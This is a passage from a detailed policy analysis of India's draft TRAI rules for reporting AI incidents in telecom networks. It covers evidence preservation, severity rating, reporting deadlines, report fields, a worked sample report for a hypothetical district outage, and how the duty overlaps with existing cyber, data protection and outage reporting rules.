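The duty to investigate also covers minor incidents, but for a trivial fault the investigation could be a two-line note by an engineer. Investigating the district outage would take much longer, and engineers rushing to restore service could destroy some of the evidence. If they reset the traffic-management system at 7 pm, they may erase the data it was using at 2 pm. Operators would need a routine for saving the system's state before resetting it, ideally an automatic one, since engineers won't want to spend ten minutes copying files during an outage.

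The operator will often lack some of the evidence. Baburajan notes that the four big operators work with multiple equipment suppliers, software developers, cloud providers and AI companies. In the district outage, the operator's own records might show which command reached the radio sites and when. The vendor's servers might hold the model version, the traffic forecast behind the command and the alternatives the model rejected.

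Although operators would be accountable for the systems they buy, press accounts mention no duty for vendors to hand over records. A vendor may be slow to share its logs because they could expose trade secrets or show that it was at fault and owes the operator money. It may also know that a rival operator has had the same fault but be barred by contract from saying so.

This problem gets worse the longer drift goes undetected. Suppose the vendor of the handover model deletes its logs after 30 days. An operator with the fixed limit would raise the alarm on 15 February, when the oldest surviving logs would date from 16 January. The logs from the first 12 days of the failure, which are the best evidence of how it began, would be gone. An operator that monitored the model's inputs would still have all the logs from the failure.

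Operators could address much of this in their contracts by requiring vendors to keep logs for a year, supply them within hours of a serious incident, and warn of known faults. Jio or Airtel can probably insist on such terms. A small operator that buys a standard cloud service may have to accept whatever the vendor offers, although it would be just as accountable under the draft. TRAI could help by publishing model clauses, or by having operators keep their own copies of the most important records for high-risk systems. Storing copies costs money, but operators would depend less on a vendor's cooperation after a failure.

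### Who rates the incident

The draft names a committee and an officer within the operator who might rate an incident's severity, but press accounts do not say who would do so or who would sign the report to TRAI. The AI Governance and Safety Committee would review the performance of AI systems, identify risks and ensure corrective action where necessary, according to Kumar. It would review the systems at least once every financial year. The designated officer would reportedly approve systems before use.

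A committee of senior staff is badly suited to making the first rating, because it may take days to assemble and most incidents will be too minor to deserve its time. A duty manager in the network control centre could make a provisional rating within the hour, using facts such as the number of customers without service, and the committee could confirm or change it later.

The designated officer would also be a poor choice because of a conflict of interest. If the officer approved the traffic-management system in March and it blacked out a district in June, a critical rating would reflect badly on that approval. The committee has a milder form of the same conflict, since it oversees the systems whose failures it would rate. An operator could reduce the problem by having its internal audit staff check a sample of the ratings, especially the moderate ones, because incidents rated moderate never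 reach TRAI.

An operator may also have to change an incident's rating. The fraud filter's mistake could seem moderate in the first week, when there are 65 complaints, and high in the third, when the operator finds that the filter has suspended 8,000 numbers. If operators could rate an incident only once, they could leave a case like this unreported without breaking any rule.

### When the clock starts

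The draft would require operators to inform TRAI of critical and high incidents "in a prescribed format, manner and timeframe", as quoted by Business Standard. The length of that timeframe is still open, and so is when it would start, which could matter just as much.

TRAI could count the reporting deadline from when the incident occurs. The government's draft telecom cyber security rules of 2024 did this, requiring operators to report a security incident within six hours of its occurrence, according to PRS Legislative Research's *2024 Draft Telecom Rules on Interception, Temporary Suspension of Services* (2024). An operator could not then gain time by investigating slowly. But in the district outage, a six-hour limit would expire at 8 pm, 14 hours before engineers knew that AI was involved. In the bypass example, it would expire on 4 January, a week before even the most sensitive rule raised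 an alarm. The operator would miss the deadline through no fault of its own, and would then have a reason to argue that the failure began later.

Counting from awareness avoids that unfairness, but TRAI would have to say what the operator must be aware of. The operator in the district outage knows almost at once that service has failed, and it may suspect the AI system by evening, but it doesn't confirm the cause until 10 the next morning. If only confirmation counted, an operator could postpone its deadline by making little effort to find the cause. TRAI would also have to decide whose awareness counts. If a vendor's engineer finds the fault on Tuesday and tells the operator on Friday, the deadline falls three days earlier if the engineer's awareness counts than if only the operator's does.

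The reporting period could start when the operator rates the incident's severity, since the duty to report depends on that rating. With a six-hour limit, the report on the district outage would be due at 10 pm on the second day. This is the easiest rule for operators to follow and also the easiest to abuse, because they decide when to make the rating. It would work only with a second time limit, such as a requirement to make a provisional rating within 24 hours of the first entry in the database. Any later upgrade to high or critical would have to start a new reporting period.

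The reporting period should probably start when the operator has good reason to suspect that AI contributed to a serious failure. An automatic match between an outage and a recent change to an AI system would be one such reason, and it would leave a time stamp that TRAI could check. This test would somewhat penalise operators that monitor their systems closely, because they will suspect AI earlier and more often. TRAI could offset this by treating early reports that turn out to be wrong as normal.

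How much an operator can say by the deadline depends on whether TRAI wants one report or two. With a single report, a short deadline would make operators guess at the cause. A longer deadline would allow better explanations, but TRAI would learn of a dangerous model later, while other operators were still running it. An early notice followed by a full report would avoid this trade-off. On the evening of the outage, the operator would tell TRAI that a district had lost service and that it suspected its AI traffic-management system. It would explain the cause after investigating. The operator would not need the vendor's logs for the early notice, and if the vendor still had not supplied them when the full report was due, the operator could say so.

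Requiring two reports adds paperwork, and the early notice would be of little use for slow failures. If the dropped-call rate has been rising for six weeks, it hardly matters whether TRAI hears on Monday evening or Thursday. A sensible compromise would be to require an early notice only for critical incidents and a single, later report for high ones.

### Correction and closure

Engineers start correcting a failure before the report is due, and sometimes before anybody has recognised it as an AI incident. In the district outage, engineers restore the old settings at 7 pm and customers can make calls again. But the model that produced the faulty settings is still in place and could produce them again the following week. Until the operator understands the failure, it could run the network on fixed rules or have an engineer approve each change. It would have to prepare either fallback in advance,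 since a control centre that has relied on the AI system for years may no longer have enough people who can do the work by hand.

The draft requires assessments before a modification, which could delay a lasting repair. If the handover model needs retraining on data from the bypass, calls would keep dropping while the assessments were carried out. TRAI could allow a shorter assessment for urgent repairs, with the full one to follow. Skipping assessments altogether would be risky, because a model retrained in a hurry on data from fast traffic might start dropping calls in the town.

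In Kumar's account, the committee ensures corrective action, so it would be the obvious body to decide when an incident is closed. No press account describes a test for closure. If restored service were enough, the operator could close the district outage on the first evening, before it had found the cause. A stricter test would require the operator first to repair or withdraw the model, check its other districts for the same fault, and deal with the linked complaints. Some investigations will never find a cause, particularly when the logs no longer exist. The operator should be able to close those too, with the cause marked as unknown, so that engineers aren't tempted to invent one. If the same model fails again, the committee would have grounds to reopen the earlier case.

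## What a report would contain

TRAI would prescribe the format for operators' reports of critical and high incidents, according to Free Press Journal, but press accounts do not describe the fields. Operators would need to know the fields before an incident, because some details, such as which model version was running, are hard to recover afterwards.

TRAI could draw on several Indian templates: an academic schema, a draft standard from TEC, a proposal at the ITU and the IIT Madras centre's reporting framework. One DoT official has worked on at least two of the first three. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that TRAI has chosen any of these templates.

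### The fields of an Indian schema

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a common format for recording AI failures in telecom, energy and similar sectors. Its schema lists the fields in each record, and its taxonomy provides the categories for some of those fields.

The work started from two public collections. The AI Incident Database had 759 incidents by September 2024, and the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers controversies over algorithms and automation, had 1,009. The two were hard to combine because they recorded different details. For instance, AIAAIC had no field for the affected parties, and the AI Incident Database had none for the name or purpose of the AI application.

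The proposed schema has 30 fields, four of which hold details about the submitter that the public would not see. Of the other 26, the AI Incident Database already had seven and AIAAIC had 18. Six were in neither: the version of the application, the severity of the incident, its cause, and harm to property, mental health and human rights.

Seven fields describe the AI system, and the version is probably the most useful to a regulator. Suppose three operators use the same vendor's traffic-management system, and only the one that has installed the latest update suffers an outage. The update is probably the cause, and TRAI could warn the other two before they install it. A version number is less informative for a model that keeps learning in service, since two copies of version 4.2 may behave differently after a few months in different districts. For such a model, the record would also need the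 date it was last trained or a checksum, which is a short code computed from the model file that changes whenever the file does.

The taxonomy has four categories of cause: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities and human-related AI errors, such as design flaws. The district outage fits the first. The beamforming model trained on skewed data would have to count as a design flaw, which is an acceptable fit. Model drift doesn't clearly fit any category. If a new bypass makes a handover model less accurate, nobody has misconfigured anything, and the model's design may have been sound when the operator bought it. TRAI would need to add a category for drift and another for unknown causes.

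The taxonomy has the same four severity levels as TRAI's draft. Its examples, however, class "regional outages" as moderate and only nationwide outages and complete system failures as critical. An operator that followed them could rate the district outage moderate and never report it. This does little harm in a database that accepts every incident, because the label there mainly helps researchers sort the records. In TRAI's system, whether TRAI received a report at all would depend on the label, so TRAI shouldn't copy these examples.

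A report would have eight fields for harm: physical, environmental, property, psychological, reputational, economic, legal or regulatory, and human rights. The definitions name kinds of harm but set no units, so one operator might enter "lost income" under economic harm and another an amount in rupees. Some fields also mix harm to the public with harm to the operator. The examples of reputational harm include loss of trust in service providers, and those of economic harm include lost revenue. TRAI has little use for an operator's estimate of the damage to its own reputation, and it would do better to ask about harm to customers separately.

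Because every report comes from a telecom company, the field for the affected sector seems useful only if operators also enter the sectors that depend on the network, such as banking when a bank's customers do not receive their one-time passwords. The location field works well for the district outage but badly for a spam filter that runs nationwide. For the filter, the part of the network involved is more useful, and the taxonomy has six categories for this, including the core network, the access network and cloud infrastructure.

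The schema's main weakness for TRAI's purpose comes from its origins in public databases, which also explain its fields for an article link and news sources. An operator knows far more than a news report contains, but the schema has no separate field for how long a failure lasted, when the operator detected it, whether an employee approved the AI system's decision or what engineers did to correct it. Its single date field is especially awkward for slow failures. A report on the handover model would need a series of weekly measurements, which an operator would have if it followed the ITU's monitoring recommendation, as CADE describes it.

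### From the schema to official drafts

Agarwal was working at TEC when he and Nene wrote the schema, and TEC's draft standard closely resembles it. Under the draft, companies, developers and public institutions would be asked to report events such as telecom outages, power grid failures, security breaches and "AI mismanagement", according to *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025), published in the newspaper Mint in June 2025. The schema's taxonomy also includes all of these events. Reports would include the AI application, cause, location, affected sector and severity of harm, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

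It is unclear whether TEC has adopted the draft or numbered it as a standard. Digital Watch reports that the draft encourages self-regulation and puts learning from incidents ahead of penalising those who report them, so TEC probably intended it to be voluntary. TRAI could still make the same fields compulsory for operators by prescribing them as its format. It would then have to decide which fields an operator may leave empty, which matters much less in a voluntary scheme.

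India has also taken the idea to the ITU. In September 2025 the DoT submitted a *Proposal for a new work item* (2025) with a draft text and a formal justification, which led to a planned Recommendation called J.AIID-IBC. The ITU's work programme page, *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks*, lists Agarwal as one of three editors. In January 2026 the page showed the work as under study, with a target date of July. The DoT submitted a *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC* (2026) on 20 June, in time for a meeting in early July.

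The planned Recommendation is for cable networks rather than mobile ones, and some of the failures it covers, such as badly personalised services or weaknesses in digital rights management, have nothing to do with the district outage. TRAI could still borrow two of its features. First, the records would be machine-readable, so software at TRAI could reject a report in which the outage ends before it begins, or alert staff when a second operator names the same product and version. Second, the taxonomy is meant to align with operational performance indicators, so operators could fill in a report largely from measurements they already make.

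### Two broader frameworks

CeRAI's framework, published in October 2025 for AI in every sector, recommends a taxonomy that covers the origin of the data, evidence about the incident, correlation and causation, patterns of use, and context such as language and culture. Language could be the most important field in some telecom reports. If a chatbot is right in Hindi but wrong in Tamil about the rules for keeping a number, the fault would look random in a record that omitted the language. Agarwal and Nene's schema has no field for language.

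CeRAI also distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. For a near miss, the operator could record that nobody lost service but that 400,000 people might have. The schema's harm fields cover damage done, so the same event could look unimportant under it.

The framework has a reporting form, and separate annexes for an incident note and a response note. Separate notes would suit a network failure, because the operator learns what went wrong and how to fix it at different times. CeRAI's definition of an AI incident also covers violations of constitutional rights and threats to national security, which a network engineer can't be expected to assess during an outage. TRAI could leave those questions to a later report by the operator's lawyers.

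The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria intended for use across countries and sectors. They cover the incident and its harms, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model and the task it performed. They also cover the system's level of automation, which the Indian schema omits and which would be valuable to add for telecom. If the traffic-management system made the faulty change by itself, TRAI might ask why no engineer had to approve it. If an engineer approved it, it would be better to ask whether the engineer had enough time and information to notice the mistake.

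The OECD framework is too general for TRAI's form without additions, since a mobile operator needs to report details such as failed radio sites and lost emergency calls. But if TRAI kept the OECD's terms wherever they fit, researchers could compare Indian incidents with those elsewhere. The ITU likewise intends its Recommendation to work alongside the OECD's reporting guidelines.

### A sample report for the district outage

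The following report on the district outage mostly uses Agarwal and Nene's fields, but the last six rows are not in their schema. All details are invented, including the cause that the investigation eventually finds.

| Field | Entry | When the operator could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Loss of mobile service across one district | Within hours |
| Date and time | Day 1, 2 pm | Within hours |
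| Location | The district, with a list of failed radio sites | Within hours |
| Affected parties | 400,000 customers | Estimate within hours; final count after investigation |
| Sectors | Telecom; local shops and health services | Telecom within hours; others after investigation |
| Application and purpose | AI traffic-management system that sets capacity at radio sites | Suspected within hours; confirmed at 10 am on day 2 |
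| Version | 4.2 | Within hours from the operator's records; otherwise when the vendor replies |
| Deployer and developer | The operator; its vendor | Within hours |
| Severity | Critical | Provisional rating within hours; final rating at 4 pm on day 2 |
| Cause (category) | AI misconfiguration | Suspected within hours; confirmed at 10 am on day 2 |
| Cause (explanation) | Traffic data stopped arriving, and the model treated the missing values as zero demand | After investigation |
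| Physical harm | Two people could not call an ambulance | After investigation |
| Economic harm | Shops could not take mobile payments | After investigation |
| End of outage | Day 1, 7 pm | Within hours |
| Risk class | High | Before the incident |
| Level of automation | The system made the change without an engineer's approval | Within hours, if the command log survives |
| Immediate correction | Engineers restored the old settings and switched off automatic changes | Within hours |
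| Lasting correction | The vendor added a check for missing data | After investigation |
| Linked complaints | 1,900 | After investigation |

The high-risk class follows Kumar's suggestion for traffic-management systems. The complaints would come from the separate database of user harm that EconoTimes describes.

By 8 pm on the first day, the operator could fill in enough of the table to send an early notice, and TRAI could then ask other operators whether they use the same product.

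The operator can choose the category "AI misconfiguration" almost at once, because it describes the command that reached the radio sites, but it doesn't explain why the model issued that command. The other entry for cause, the missing traffic data, explains this and indicates what to repair, since retraining the model would be pointless if the next gap in the data had the same effect. If TRAI's form accepted a category alone, the operator could complete the report without finding out why the model issued the command.

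Harm is the hardest part to fill in. A phone with no network cannot leave a record of a failed emergency call with the operator, so the two cases in the table would have to come from complaints, hospitals or the police, which could take weeks. On the first evening, the accurate entry for physical harm is "not yet known", not "none found". If the form had only an empty box, readers could not tell which was meant, and a researcher who later counted the empty boxes as zeros would conclude that outages rarely hurt anyone. The form also needs a third option, "does not apply", for fields such as the language of a chatbot.

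Operators should add later entries beside the earlier ones instead of replacing them. An operator might first estimate that 90,000 customers lost service, then correct the figure to 400,000 two days later. The mistake may be innocent, but TRAI would want to know if the operator's first estimates were low in nearly every report, and it could see that pattern only if each report kept the original figures.

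### Categories and free text

Free text lets an engineer describe a failure that nobody expected when TRAI wrote the form, but it is hard to count. Three operators might describe the same kind of fault as a "parameter error", a "bad configuration push" and an "optimiser failure", and a search for any one phrase would miss the other two operators' reports. The schema combines categories with a summary of up to 250 words. That length seems about right for a first notice, though an investigation of the district outage would need several pages.

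Categories make incidents easy to count, but the counts are reliable only if different people choose the same category for the same event. The taxonomy's incident types overlap. The district outage is a "network disruption" because of its effect, which was that customers lost service, and "AI mismanagement" because of its cause, which was a faulty decision by the system. If the form allowed only one type, half the operators might pick each, and TRAI could mistake a difference in how they fill in the form for a difference in their networks. Separate fields for effect and cause would avoid this.

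TRAI could test the categories before making them compulsory. Suppose two reviewers independently assign one of the four causes to 100 past incidents and agree on 80. That sounds good, but if each of them puts 70 incidents under AI misconfiguration and ten under each of the other causes, chance alone would produce agreement on about 52, since 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The usual correction, known as Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

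(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

The reviewers thus achieved only 58 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. Such a result would be a reason to rewrite the definitions and test them again. In their later law article, Agarwal and Nene suggest a pilot under the regulatory sandbox provision of the Telecommunications Act, 2023, which allows controlled trials. A pilot could reveal such problems early, which matters because changing the categories after two years would make the old records hard to compare with the new ones.

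The choice of category can also shift blame. An operator may prefer "AI misconfiguration", which suggests the vendor is at fault, while the vendor may prefer to report human error in the operator's control centre. Requiring a sentence or two of evidence for the chosen cause would make a self-serving choice easier to spot.

### Personal data and trade secrets

A report on the district outage needs no personal data, and a report on a fraud filter that wrongly suspended 8,000 numbers needs little. TRAI can judge the scale from the count and the pattern from the share of affected customers who topped up in another state. The operator can keep the list of numbers, which it needs to restore service.

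Free text carries more risk of identifying people. If a summary mentions a man in a named village who could not call an ambulance at 3.40 pm, his neighbours will know who he is even without his name. The operator could instead write "one failed emergency call" and give a reference number for the full complaint, so that a TRAI investigator could ask for the details if they mattered. CeRAI recommends that incident databases anonymise their data, limit what it can be used for and restrict access by role.

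Agarwal and Nene want anonymisation to protect both business secrets and the reporting company's identity. Hiding the company's name would achieve little in the district outage, because everyone in the district knows whose phones stopped working. TRAI also has to know which operator sent a report so that it can ask questions about it. Anonymity is more realistic in the version that TRAI shares with other operators, and it would work better for a fault in an internal forecasting tool than for a public outage.

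Trade secrets are a problem mainly in the fields on version, technology and cause, which affect the vendor's interests as well as the operator's. Agarwal and Nene suggest that oversight focus on measures of performance and fairness and not require companies to disclose sensitive model architectures. This works for most of the sample report. TRAI can understand that the model treated missing data as zero demand without knowing its internal structure or training data.

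That sentence about the cause may still embarrass the vendor, but it is the one other operators most need to read. TRAI could split the form into a core that it may share and an annex of technical evidence that it keeps to itself. The core should explain the cause in terms general enough to protect the design. If operators could mark any field as confidential, they would probably mark the most useful ones first, whatever confidentiality rules TRAI adopted.

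### Comparing reports from different operators

Agarwal and Nene complained in an earlier paper (*Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024*) that agencies, companies and researchers lacked standard ways to share incident data. A common form would solve only part of this problem, because operators can fill in the same field differently.

Two operators may report the same AI application under different names, one using the vendor's product name and the other a name its own engineers invented. TRAI's software would then treat two failures of the same product as unrelated. Vendors could assign each product a fixed identifier, which operators would copy into their reports along with the version.

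Operators also need a rule for counting affected customers. In the district outage, 400,000 customers might normally use the network there, and perhaps 310,000 of them had their phones switched on at 2 pm. Either figure is defensible, but if one operator reported the higher figure and another the lower, the first operator's outage would look almost 30 per cent larger than an identical one at the second.

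Raw totals can mislead even when operators count incidents the same way. Suppose one operator runs 60 high-risk systems and reports 12 serious incidents in a year, while another runs ten and reports four. The first has 0.2 incidents per system and the second has 0.4, so the operator with fewer reports has twice the incident rate. TRAI could make this comparison only if operators also told it how many high-risk systems they run, perhaps once a year. Even then, a low rate might mean that an operator rarely checks whether AI caused an incident.

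For the moderate and low incidents that operators keep to themselves, TRAI could adopt a federated database, which CeRAI recommends. Local databases remain separate, but a central body can query them and combine the results. TRAI could then count the incidents of any severity that involved version 4.2 of a certain product, without collecting a full report on each. This would work only if every operator stored the version in the same way, so TRAI would have to prescribe the core fields for the operators' databases as well as for the reports.

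## How the duty would overlap with India's existing reporting rules

Operators already have to report cyber attacks to the national cyber response team and the DoT, and large outages to TRAI. From May 2027 they will also have to report breaches of personal data to a new Data Protection Board. How much TRAI would learn from an additional AI report depends on the kind of failure.

### Cyber incidents

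The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, receives reports of cyber incidents from every sector. Under its 2013 rules, as Agarwal and Nene quote them, a real or suspected event can count as a cyber incident if it harms critical services by impairing a network's availability and causes disruption. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so it arguably includes the district outage.

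However, operators only have to report the types of incident on a list. The current list, in CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), has 20 types, most of them attacks of some kind. The last entry covers "attacks or malicious/ suspicious activities" that affect AI and machine learning systems. An operator must therefore report tampering with the data that a traffic-management model receives, but this entry doesn't cover a bad decision that the model makes without outside interference.

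The word "suspicious" makes an outage harder to judge in its first few hours. A command that shuts down hundreds of radio sites for no obvious reason looks a lot like sabotage, and the 2013 definitions include suspected events. An operator that could not rule out an intruder by the evening would be wise to notify CERT-In, even if it had to correct the report the next morning.

Another entry covers "attacks or incident" affecting digital payment systems, so it may not require an attack. A spam filter that blocks a bank's one-time passwords affects digital payments, but the list's heading limits it to cyber security incidents, which the 2013 rules define as events that violate a security policy. An accidental filtering error probably falls outside that definition, though the wording is arguable. CERT-In (2022) explains each incident type in its answers to common questions, and TRAI could usefully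 do the same for its severity levels.

Operators must report an incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it or being told of it. The 2013 rules required only a report within a reasonable time, according to the law firm Trilegal. CERT-In accepts reports by email, phone and fax, publishes a reporting format on its website and can demand further details.

The directions also require companies to keep logs of all their information and communication systems in India for 180 days, and to supply them when they report an incident. These logs could also help with AI investigations. A vendor that deleted its logs after 30 days, as in the handover model example, might already be breaking the directions if they apply to it. But the directions do not specify what a log must contain, so an operator could record every command a model issued without recording the forecasts behind them.

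The Telecom Cyber Security Rules require a separate report to the central government, in practice the DoT. The government issued the rules on 21 November 2024, according to *The Telecommunications Act, 2023* on India Code, the official legal database. The rules define a security incident as "an event having real or potential risk on telecom cyber security". An operator must describe the incident and the affected system within six hours of becoming aware of it. Within 24 hours, it must add the number of users affected, the duration, the area, the effect on service and the remedial measures. An amendment in October 2025 extended the rules to businesses that use phone numbers to identify their customers, but it did not make ordinary malfunctions reportable.

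The words "potential risk" could cover an accident that exposes a security weakness. In the sample report on the district outage, the model treated missing traffic data as zero demand. An attacker who learned of this could black out a district by blocking the data, so a cautious operator might report the outage. Agarwal and Nene read the definition as limited to cyber security risks, and most operators would probably prefer this narrower reading.

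A third set of rules, the Government of India's *Telecommunications (Critical Telecommunication Infrastructure) Rules, 2024*, applies only to networks that the government designates as critical. The rules came into force on 22 November 2024. A network qualifies if its disruption could have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health or safety, according to the legal publisher SCC Online. Operators must report security incidents in these networks to the government within six hours. The draft of these rules had allowed only two hours, according to Digital Watch's *India introduces new rules for critical telecom infrastructure*.

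The same rules could delay repairs after an AI failure. Digital Watch reports that operators need government approval for remote repairs and upgrades to critical infrastructure. If a vendor abroad wanted to install a corrected traffic-management model in a designated network, the operator might have to wait for approval and manage traffic by fixed rules in the meantime.

### Breaches of personal data

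The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires companies to report personal data breaches. A breach must compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data, so the Act does not cover a failure that affects only the network. The implementing rules were still a draft when Agarwal and Nene wrote. The government published the final rules in November 2025, and the breach duty takes effect 18 months later, in mid-May 2027.

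From then on, an operator will have to inform the Data Protection Board and every affected customer of a breach without delay. The first notice to the Board must describe the breach's nature, extent, timing and likely impact. Within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, the operator must send the Board a fuller account, including the causes, the remedial measures and the notices it gave to customers.

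The duty to report data breaches applies to breaches of any size. A chatbot that shows one customer's bill to another could cause a reportable breach, although the operator might rate the same event low under TRAI's draft. The district outage is a far larger failure, but it is not a data breach because it cuts off customers' signal without compromising their personal data.

### Network outages

Of India's existing reporting rules, TRAI's outage rule is the closest to the proposed AI duty. Under TRAI's 2024 quality-of-service regulations, an outage is significant if mobile service is unavailable in a district for more than four hours. TRAI's *Direction under section 13* (2024) requires operators to report such outages within 24 hours of their start. Operators must report them whatever the cause, whether a flood, a power failure or a bad decision by an AI system.

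In the first part of the report form, the operator enters the district, the number of radio cells and customers affected, the technology, the start time and the primary reason, which can be a transmission failure, a hardware fault, a power failure, a core network fault or "other". Within 72 hours of restoring service, it must complete the second part with a root cause analysis and the measures it has taken to prevent a recurrence. In January 2025, TRAI (2025) replaced the accompanying guidelines and the formats for two routine reports, but not the outage form.

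In the district outage, the operator would have to send the first part by 2 pm on the second day, four hours after its engineers confirmed that the AI system was responsible. The second part would be due by 7 pm on the fourth day. TRAI should therefore learn of the AI failure within days even without the new guidelines, as long as the operator mentions it in the root cause analysis.

The outage rule has a serious weakness, because it applies only when a whole district loses service. In August 2026, TRAI's *Draft Amendments in 'The Standards of Quality of Service of Access'* (2026) acknowledged that long outages affecting many subscribers in one or more districts sometimes go unreported to TRAI. It proposed that the rule also cover outages in which more than 10 per cent of subscribers in a licensed service area lose all service for over four hours.

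That is a high threshold, because most of India's 22 licensed service areas are about the size of a state. If the 10 per cent refers to an operator's own customers, an operator with 20 million customers in the area would have to lose service to more than two million of them. The district outage affects 400,000, so it would meet this test only if the operator had fewer than four million customers in the whole area. If one small town in the district kept its signal, the outage might meet neither test.

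For fixed-line broadband, TRAI also proposed to count slow service. An outage would be significant if more than 10 per cent of subscribers in the service area had no service, or had speeds at least 20 per cent below the declared typical speed, for over four hours. TRAI did not propose an equivalent for mobile networks, where many of the AI systems in question operate.

TRAI issued the final amendments on 1 December 2026. They strengthen the reporting of broadband outages and take effect on 1 January 2027, with some parts following on 1 April, according to Prokerala's *TRAI tightens 5G, broadband quality rules to protect users*. The final outage tests may differ from those proposed in August, because TRAI changed at least one other figure. It lowered the required accuracy of coverage maps from the proposed 98 per cent to 95 per cent, as reported by Baburajan (2026) in *TRAI Tightens 5G and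 Broadband Quality Rules for Jio, Airtel, Vodafone Idea*.

### The district outage under each rule

The table applies each duty to the district outage as it stands, with no attacker and no leak of personal data.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Does the district outage qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions | CERT-In | Six hours after noticing | Probably not, unless the operator suspects an attack |
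| Telecom Cyber Security Rules | DoT | Six hours after becoming aware; more details within 24 hours | Probably not, unless the operator sees a security risk |
| Critical Telecommunication Infrastructure Rules | Central government | Six hours | Probably not; applies only to security incidents in designated networks |
| Data protection rules, from May 2027 | Data Protection Board and affected customers | Without delay; fuller account to the Board within 72 hours | No |
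| TRAI outage rule | TRAI | 24 hours after the start; root cause within 72 hours of restoration | Yes, if the whole district lost service |
| Draft AI guidelines | TRAI | Not yet set | Yes, if the operator rates it critical or high |

The two duties that clearly apply, or would apply under the draft, are both owed to TRAI. The outage report would cover what customers experienced, and the AI report would mainly add details about the system that failed.

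### How wide the gap is

Agarwal and Nene argue that India's reporting rules leave out AI failures that are neither attacks nor data breaches. They say telecom law concentrates on cyber security, while the CERT-In and data protection rules cover AI only when a failure also violates security or exposes personal data. They add that none of these rules was designed for systems that act autonomously, and that the rules focus more on responding to incidents than on learning from them.

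Their main examples are slow or partial failures caused by bias and drift. They accept that a complete network failure would fit CERT-In's broad definition of a cyber incident.

The argument is convincing for the cyber security, telecom security and data protection rules it covers, but it leaves out TRAI's outage reports, which weaken it considerably for large failures. An operator must report a district-wide outage of more than four hours even if nobody attacked the network, and it must explain how it will prevent another one, so at least on paper it has a duty to learn from failures.

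TRAI would still learn less from an outage report than from a good AI report. The outage form has no fields for whether an AI system was involved, which version was running or whether an engineer approved its decision. An operator could truthfully record an AI failure with "other" as the primary reason and "configuration error" as the root cause, and TRAI could not tell from the report that AI was involved.

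The gap is wider for model drift, although TRAI already receives some relevant data. Under the 2024 direction, operators send performance reports within 15 days of the end of each month or quarter, depending on the measure. The wireless report includes each cell's daily dropped-call rate, measured during the cell's busiest hour. In the handover model example, these figures should show the rise in dropped calls near the new bypass.

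But TRAI would have little reason to look there, because the area's dropped-call rate peaks at 1.6 per cent, below the regulations' benchmark of 2 per cent. If the operator reported monthly, the January figures would be due on 15 February, the same day the slowest of the three detection rules raised an alarm. Even if TRAI noticed the increase in a very large spreadsheet, it would have no indication of the cause, since a damaged antenna or a new building could equally raise the dropped-call rate.

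Partial degradation is even harder to find. TRAI's speed test requires 80 per cent of a plan's measurements to reach the typical speed that the operator advertises, so up to a fifth can fall short. If the operator has 20 million customers in the service area, the 30,000 affected in the beamforming case are only 0.15 per cent of them. The operator could easily pass even if every measurement from those 30,000 customers were poor.

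Averages hide bias for the same reason. An operator can meet every benchmark for a state while one group of villages has poor service year after year, and the performance reports do not show which customers are affected. Comparing the cell-level data with income or population figures could reveal a geographical pattern, but not whether a model gives worse service to owners of cheap handsets, which is one of the risks Agarwal and Nene list.

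The existing reports are even less likely to show failures in spam filters, fraud filters and chatbots. TRAI requires operators to deliver at least 95 per cent of text messages within their own networks, but a spam filter could block one bank's messages for three hours without much effect on that figure. A fraud filter can suspend thousands of legitimate numbers while every radio site works normally. TRAI also measures how quickly call centre staff answer, and a chatbot that wrongly turns callers away could improve that result by leaving fewer people in the queue.

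The AI duty would therefore add most for failures that the existing rules measure badly. If TRAI used its outage thresholds to decide which AI incidents are serious, such as a district losing service for four hours, nearly every AI report would concern an event that TRAI already hears about. A separate test for poor service would avoid this.

### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the facts of the district outage alter which duties apply. Each column below changes only one fact.

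| Duty | An attacker caused it | Personal data leaked | It lasted three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Telecom Cyber Security Rules | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Critical infrastructure rules | Yes, if the network is designated | Probably, if the network is designated | Probably not |
| Data protection rules, from May 2027 | No | Yes | No |
| TRAI outage rule | Yes | Yes | No |
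| Draft AI guidelines | Yes, if critical or high | Yes, if critical or high | Yes, if critical or high |

If an intruder caused the faulty change, the operator has to tell CERT-In and the DoT within six hours of becoming aware of the intrusion. If the engineers find the intruder's traces at 10 am on the second day, the reports are due at 4 pm that day, although the outage began a day earlier. The data protection duty would not apply if the intruder changed only the network settings. The operator would have to check this, because somebody who could control the system might also have copied customer records from it.

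Now suppose there was no intruder, but the faulty change also sent customers' location records to the wrong company. CERT-In's list of reportable incidents includes data leaks, even those not caused by an attack. From May 2027 the operator would also have to notify the Data Protection Board and each affected customer. If the records covered all 400,000 customers, those notices could take more work than all the other reports together. The DoT would probably want a report as well, since a leak suggests a weakness in the network's security.

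If the outage lasts three hours instead of five, the operator no longer has to send TRAI an outage report. Customers would still lose 1.2 million customer-hours of service, but of the six duties, only the AI duty would be likely to produce a prompt report. Otherwise, TRAI would see the outage only in the routine performance data, as three hours of downtime for each cell. That is about 0.4 per cent of a 30-day month, well under the 2 per cent that TRAI allows for cumulative downtime across the network.

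The shorter outage shows why a fixed time limit is a poor guide to what TRAI should learn from an AI failure. How quickly engineers restore service may depend on who is on duty, but the fault in the model and the danger to other operators that use it are the same whether the outage lasts three hours or five.

### The duplication objection

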